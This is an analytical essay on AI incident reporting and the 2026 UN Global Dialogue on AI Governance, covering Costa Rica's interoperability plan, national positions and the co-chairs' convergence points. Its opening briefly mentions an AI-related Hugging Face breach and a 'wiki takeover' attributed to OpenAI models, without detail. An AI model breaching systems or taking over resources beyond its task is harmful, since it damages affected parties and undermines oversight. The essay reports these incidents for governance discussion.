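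In September OpenAI began publishing its own reports of models behaving in unintended ways, starting with six. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12, but sets no limit for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case. The public could therefore wait longest for reports on the most important incidents, and OpenAI decides which incidents to publish.

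Stricter laws are one answer, but penalties can make companies less candid. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach and called it one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Other developers may conclude it is safer to say less. Laseter argues more generally in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that rules which discourage voluntary reports could leave governments knowing less.

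Wei and Heim's findings suggest that companies should have to report a short list of severe events, with penalties for hiding them, and have a separate, protected channel for reporting everything else. Hennis notes that under the EU's code a report is already "not an admission of wrongdoing", which may help to explain why OpenAI reported the wiki takeover even though it may not have had to.

The OECD's form also makes reporting less dependent on companies, because users, victims and campaign groups can submit reports. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach five days before OpenAI did. Outside reporting works less well when the victim doesn't know AI was involved, or when the only witnesses work for the developer. Whistleblower protection, which California's law includes, matters more in those cases.

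If companies and outsiders used the same form, regulators could estimate how many incidents both had missed. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders report 30, and 12 incidents appear in both sets. The companies caught 12 of the outsiders' 30 incidents, or 40%. If the two groups find incidents independently, the companies' 40 reports should also be about 40% of all incidents, which puts the total at about 100. Together the groups reported 58 different incidents, so about 42 went unreported.

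In practice, both groups would probably notice the same conspicuous incidents, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The calculation also depends on knowing which 12 incidents appear in both sets of reports. To match them, a regulator needs the date and country of each incident and the name of the system, all of which are optional on the OECD's form.

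## What the UN dialogue agreed on and what it left open

Costa Rica asked governments to make their approaches to five subjects, including incident reporting, compatible before the second UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Speakers from several countries supported parts of this plan at the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. But none of the five subjects appears in the four points of convergence that the co-chairs published in September.

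### How the subject reached the UN

In September 2024 a UN advisory body of experts and legislators published a report on governing AI worldwide. Its proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an AI standards exchange. The Panel and the Dialogue resulted from that report, according to Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025).

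The standards exchange would have brought together standards bodies, companies, civil society and members of the Panel. They would have kept a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI, discussed the quality of the entries and looked for gaps. The exchange would have suited a problem like the two meanings of "risk" better than a two-day meeting, because somebody would have had to enter both definitions in the same register.

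Governments took up two of these three ideas, the Panel and the Dialogue. They committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and the General Assembly created them in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, now runs a database of AI standards under the name "AI Standards Exchange". In Geneva, Syed Ahmed of Infosys mentioned such databases only in passing, as one of several possible starting points. A database makes standards easier to find, but the committees that wrote them still decide what their terms mean.

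The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, which requires only that no country insist on a vote. A month later, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue, the United States voiced its opposition in the Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to develop and govern AI themselves. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

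### Costa Rica's five items

One of the four themes in Geneva combined safe, secure and trustworthy AI with the compatibility of national rules. The session on this theme lasted nearly three hours. Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-chaired it.

Bogantes said that the world "does not need more AI principles" but a common way to prove that people are following them, according to the United Nations transcript. Her main reason was that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks people measure, which tests they accept and which languages they test in. She said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. A country without its own models or testers depends on evidence from elsewhere,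 so it needs that evidence in a form it can use.

She called her proposal "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Dialogue, countries would work on

- shared terminology;
- comparable risk classifications;
- consistent documentation;
- incident reporting systems that work together;
- methods for evaluating AI in several languages.

Each country would keep its own legal priorities and carry out the plan at a pace it could manage. Earlier in the speech, Bogantes also listed data protection and cybersecurity as areas that need basic compatibility, but the proposal leaves them out. That probably makes it more realistic, because many countries already have detailed laws on both.

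Most of the five items can build on existing work. The OECD has definitions and an incident form, ISO and the IEC have a vocabulary, and the network of government testing institutes has run joint tests in several languages. Ten months is still very little time, given that SC 42 needs almost three years to add a few terms on generative AI. Countries might choose among existing definitions by May 2027, but they could hardly write new ones.

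Risk classifications look like the hardest item. The science and technology adviser at the United Arab Emirates (UAE) foreign ministry told the session that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". The EU mostly classifies systems by their purpose, American rules vary by industry and are often voluntary, and some other countries require companies to register algorithms or label content. Countries could still make their classifications comparable without making them identical. If each country published a list of the uses that put a system in its strictest category, the company with the CV-sorting program could at least see where it faces the heaviest duties. That would take much less agreement than a common definition of "high-risk".

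### How much should be the same everywhere

Almost everyone in the session wanted national rules to work together, and many added that this must not mean identical rules. Speakers disagreed about how much countries need to have in common.

| Speaker | What should be common | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | The few components that matter most to most countries | A single standard could sink to the lowest common denominator and hold back innovation |
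| Japan | What countries find in common when they compare their existing frameworks | Countries are diverse, so the work has to start from the bottom |
| EU data protection official | Basic safety and ethical rules | Flying is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York |
| Latvia | Evaluation methods, open benchmarks, and minimum rules on the origin of data and on incident reports | Leading models serve small languages worse, and countries can't warn one another about manipulated data |
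| Pakistan | Safety norms developed within the UN | Otherwise a few states and companies export their standards to everyone else |

Leonardo Cervera Navas, an official at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions, made the comparison with aviation. A week earlier, Finlay (2026) had also presented aviation as a model in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. In 1944 governments set up a UN agency for civil aviation, which replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework and contributed to a sharp fall in accident rates.

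The comparison is limited because those governments had negotiated a treaty, which the Dialogue can't do. Aviation authorities also agree on what a crash is. With AI, one country may see a wrongly suspended benefit as a violation of rights and another as an administrative error that the claimant can appeal.

The World Meteorological Organization is a more modest model. Its secretary-general, Celeste Saulo, told the session that weather services have used common standards to exchange data across borders for more than 150 years. They trust one another's forecasts partly because they can compare them with the weather that follows. An official who judges an AI system used in welfare to be low-risk can't make that check unless somebody reports what happened to the claimants. Incident reporting is therefore the most valuable item on Costa Rica's list, since without it countries could agree on every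 term and never find out that their assessments were wrong.

The UAE's adviser had a related reason for wanting better reporting. Regulators may not learn of a failure in another country before it happens again in their own. She overstated the problem by saying there is no legal duty to report, since the EU and California both have one. But neither has to publish the reports it receives, so regulators elsewhere may still not learn of failures in time. She also described a gap that countries can close without the UN's help. A state may have strict rules for AI in banking, because it already has a banking regulator, but ignore equally risky uses in fields that have no regulator.

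Latvia wants incident reports to cover damage to data too. Latvian has about two million speakers, and people who collected text for an open European model had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network. They had no channel for warning other developers. Under the OECD's definitions, a contaminated collection of text would be at most an AI hazard until it led to harm, and the OECD's form has only an optional field for a link to the training data.

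Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, an American organisation that studies bias in AI, argued that incident reports should include the people harmed as well as the model. If nobody records who they were, it is hard to compensate them later or notice that most belong to the same group. The warehouse worker's report, for example, could be complete on the OECD's form without mentioning that people with irregular incomes receive half of the mistaken flags.

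Companies may settle some common terms before governments do. The Model Context Protocol is a technical specification for connecting AI systems to other software. Ravin Thambapillai, who runs the software company Credal, said it went from an announcement to the worldwide norm in about 18 months because it solved a problem that developers had every day. The early version lacked proper rules for checking whether an AI system has permission to take an action, so developers had to add them later. A common standard can therefore spread quickly without a treaty or a vote, but its first users may have to do without safeguards.

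### The United States and China

The United States took part at working level. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, the head of her office, had been blunter in February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he rejected global governance of AI and recalled Vice President J.D. Vance's attempt a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical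 infrastructure and deepfakes, including on "the identification of real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He added that the administration had not yet decided how to do this.

The US position had changed little by the autumn. On 19 November, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

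Helberg's remarks leave some room for Costa Rica's plan, because a common incident report helps governments identify harms without requiring an international body to set rules. But he was talking about partners, so the United States might prefer to share such reports with only a few allies. Its stated objections to earlier international efforts include Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and those objections would apply in a forum that includes China.

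China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, also called for a focus on capacity-building and said that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". The summary of his speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026), contains nothing about common definitions or incident reports, but he was speaking in the session on AI divides, where those subjects were less likely to come up.

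Eleven days later, the chair's statement at China's AI conference was more specific. It called for stronger safeguards for the most advanced models and for international technical standards, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The statement also backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish. Tanner and colleagues describe the organization as part of an alternative structure for governing AI. They report that participants at a meeting of AI policy specialists noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined.

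China can support the UN and build its own organisation at the same time, and smaller countries also take part in more than one process. El Salvador provided one of the Dialogue's two overall co-chairs. In June, it and Costa Rica joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for AI and semiconductors.

### Which requests survived

The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. In it they identify four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces. In short:

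1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children from AI-related harms, throughout the life of an AI system.
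4. Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate on inclusive and interoperable approaches, for which the UN offers a distinctive platform.

"Risks" appears once in the text of the four points, as something to weigh against opportunities, and "harms" appears only in connection with children. Neither word has a definition. Costa Rica's specific requests disappeared at different stages:

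| Request | Session co-chairs' closing remarks | Four points of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terminology | Yes, as "common definitions" | No |
| Comparable risk classifications | No | No |
| Consistent documentation | Partly, as a way of matching evidence to legal requirements | No |
| Compatible incident reporting | Yes | No |
| Evaluation in several languages | Yes | No, but they mention AI's linguistic implications |
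| Interoperable approaches in general | Yes | Yes |

The co-chairs didn't necessarily ignore a request that is missing from the four points, since the full summary also covers the discussions. They may have seen too little agreement on it or thought it too detailed for a general statement. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

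The convergence on capacity may also help with safety. Pakistan's delegate argued that a country can't trust what it can't assess, and that the ability to evaluate AI is therefore part of safety. Investment in capacity would serve both capacity and safety if some of it paid for people who can test a chatbot in Urdu or investigate an incident, but probably not if it all went into data centres.

Child protection is the only kind of harm prevention that the four points single out. In June, G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI child safety pledge in Geneva. Perhaps child protection was included because governments with very different views of rights and regulation all want it. They would still need shared definitions to act on it together. If one country counts 17-year-olds as children and another only counts people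 up to 15, their figures on harm from companion chatbots won't be comparable.

### Human rights and participation

The agreement on human rights looks weaker when compared with the countries' own statements. Three legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, or in the statements of Türkiye and Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to international human rights law. The scholars conclude that countries disagree about the need for an approach based on human rights.

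The evidence doesn't quite support such a clear division. Uruguay included human rights in its own statement, but it also delivered the bloc's joint statement (Group of 77, 2026), which left them out. A phrase missing from a bloc's statement may therefore show only what all its members could accept. It also suggests that such words could easily disappear from a text the whole UN had to agree on.

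CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises a joint report in which five civil society groups asked for much firmer commitments. They wanted the co-chairs' summary to include "red lines" against mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. None of these is among the four points. The groups also asked for a working group on how to establish whether images, text and recordings are authentic. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, had made the same request in the session, arguing that every other safeguard is weaker when people can't tell what is real.

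The groups' other complaints were about who could take part. They asked the UN to help participants from developing countries get visas, confirm speakers at least two weeks ahead, and give people who don't get to speak another way to contribute. A researcher from an Indian centre for responsible AI could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read out her statement on letting ordinary people report AI incidents.

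Those who did speak had little time. Panellists in the session had three minutes for each answer, and delegates' microphones switched off automatically when their time ran out. The Universal Postal Union's representative was cut off while starting to explain what the union had done about AI in the post. The strict limits allowed more people to speak but left almost no time to answer objections. For example, the UAE and Cervera Navas gave incompatible views on common rules within half an hour of each other, and nobody had time to work out where they differed.

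Some observers wanted more substance as well. Tanner and colleagues report that several people at a specialists' meeting took a positive view, because governments from the Global South had a real chance to shape the discussion for the first time. Others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear. They pointed out that the Panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, although the UN describes it as annual. In her closing remarks, Finlay similarly called for work to continue between meetings so that each one doesn't have to start over.

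### Whether the Dialogue should negotiate

Governments could get firmer results by negotiating them. In January the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate and implement. The roadmap would have included both a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and better compatibility between national rules. In Geneva, a Mexican academic went further and asked for a binding minimum that applies in every country, and Bangladesh wanted binding legal obligations alongside ethical standards.

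A negotiated text would give governments something specific to carry out. But the United States, which rejects global governance, could take part in the Dialogue because nobody has to sign anything there, and it might well have stayed away from a negotiation. A negotiated text would also have to satisfy countries that disagree about rights, regulation and the role of the UN, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues. The inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept.

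A forum without negotiations may be enough for countries to agree on common terms and reporting forms. If Costa Rica, Latvia and South Korea recorded AI incidents in the same format, they could exchange reports without waiting for the United States or China, and other countries could join once they saw the benefit. One participant at the specialists' meeting compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor, with existing institutions doing most of the work.

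This approach is much weaker against dangers that depend on what a few powerful countries do. If the United States and China each let their companies release a dangerous model because the other might do so first, a shared definition of "dangerous" won't stop either country. The specialists doubted that the UN would achieve much on such questions unless those two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving models with published weights.

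### What happens before New York

On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed two new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back to back with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. Before that, the Panel plans short papers on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The paper on governance instruments could help countries choose which standards and reporting rules to copy.

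Unlike their predecessors, the new co-chairs must also run the consultations on "common understandings" about priority areas, in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Dialogue will still not negotiate, but the consultations come close to negotiation because governments will have to reach an agreement.

Supporters of Costa Rica's plan therefore have to persuade other governments to treat shared terms and incident reports as a priority area. Co-chair Cha may be sympathetic, since Cha's country belongs to the network of testing institutes and its AI framework has been matched with NIST's. Governments also seem more likely to agree to compatible incident reports than to common risk classifications, because they can exchange facts about a failure without first agreeing how strictly to regulate the system that caused it.
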